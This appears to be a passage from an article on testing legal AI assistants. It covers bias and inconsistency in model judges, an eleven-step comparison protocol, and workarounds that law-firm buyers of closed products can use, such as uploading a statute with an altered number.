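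Judges can also favor their own work or that of related models. All three judges in *GPBam* were among the models tested. After an adjustment for essay quality, the scores for the judges' own essays fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points out of 100, while those of other models from the same companies fell by at most 0.6. These changes were small, but the adjustment cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lead over Qwen3.5-397b from 2.3 points to 0.2. A more serious concern is that the panel may have been too lenient on the errors a client would care about most. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 21 of the essays, it ranked them much as the panel had, but it penalized invented provisions and reversed results more heavily than the panel did.

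A model used to grade answers may give different verdicts on the same answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, OpenAI's Luna model graded 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71. At that rate, grading one assistant's 100 answers twice would change about 13 verdicts, even though the answers were identical.

### A test protocol

A tester with full access to both systems could proceed as follows.

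1. Choose the sense of "comparable" that matters, set the margin and define a harmful error before seeing any answers. Magesh and colleagues registered their questions publicly in advance for a similar reason.
2. Fix the version date and collect the law as it stood that day. Chae and colleagues chose 30 April 2025, because search engines still ranked pages from before a 2022 reform at the top. If a question concerns past events, give their date too. Huang and colleagues found that even GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models do worse on cases under superseded law.
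3. For each question, list the facts that a right answer needs and the provisions that supply them. A second lawyer should check the list.
4. Log the passages each system received, including their versions and order.
5. Label the evidence for each answer as full, partial or absent by comparing the passages with the list. The people doing this should not see the answers.
6. Match the instructions, especially on how to cite and whether the assistant may decline.
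7. Run the questions closed-book and in the oracle condition as well. On the petition questions, GPT-4o scored 24.5% closed-book, 44.0% with five retrieved provisions and 59.0% with the right ones. Perfect search would therefore have added about 15 points, and the remaining errors came from reading, reasoning or grading.
8. Repeat every run at least three times, alternating the assistants. Report the share of questions that each gets right every time along with its average.
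9. Score correctness, groundedness and harm separately, hiding which assistant wrote each answer. Any model judge should come from a company that made neither assistant's model.
10. Have at least two lawyers independently mark every question on which the assistants disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, where shared errors would otherwise stay hidden.
11. Compare the assistants question by question within each evidence label, and check the interval against the margin.

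### What the buyer of a closed product can do

A law firm that buys access to a closed product can still set the criteria, repeat the questions and have lawyers mark the answers, but it usually can't carry out steps that require seeing or controlling what goes into the prompt.

| Step out of reach | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Fixing the version of the law | State the date in every question, and include some whose answers changed with a recent amendment, to reveal which version the product used |
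| Logging the passages | Save the list of sources, and ask for the exact text behind each claim |
| Labelling all the evidence | Label the cited sources only, since the model may have received others |
| Matching the standing instructions | Put the same request about citing and declining in every question |
| Running closed-book | Upload a copy of the statute with a changed number, and see which number the answer gives |
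| Running the oracle condition | Paste the right provisions into the question |
| Freezing the product | Record the date and model setting, test both products in the same week, and repeat some questions at the end |

A large customer may be able to negotiate for retrieval logs and notice of changes, which would replace several of these substitutes.

The changed-number test adapts what Kordjamshidi and colleagues did with tax statutes. Suppose a firm uploads California's deposit section with "21 calendar days" changed to 17. An assistant that answers 17 has used the file, while one that answers 21 has relied on memory or another source. A product that also searches its own library may point out the conflict. The grader should count that as a good answer, because a lawyer given a faulty copy would want to know.
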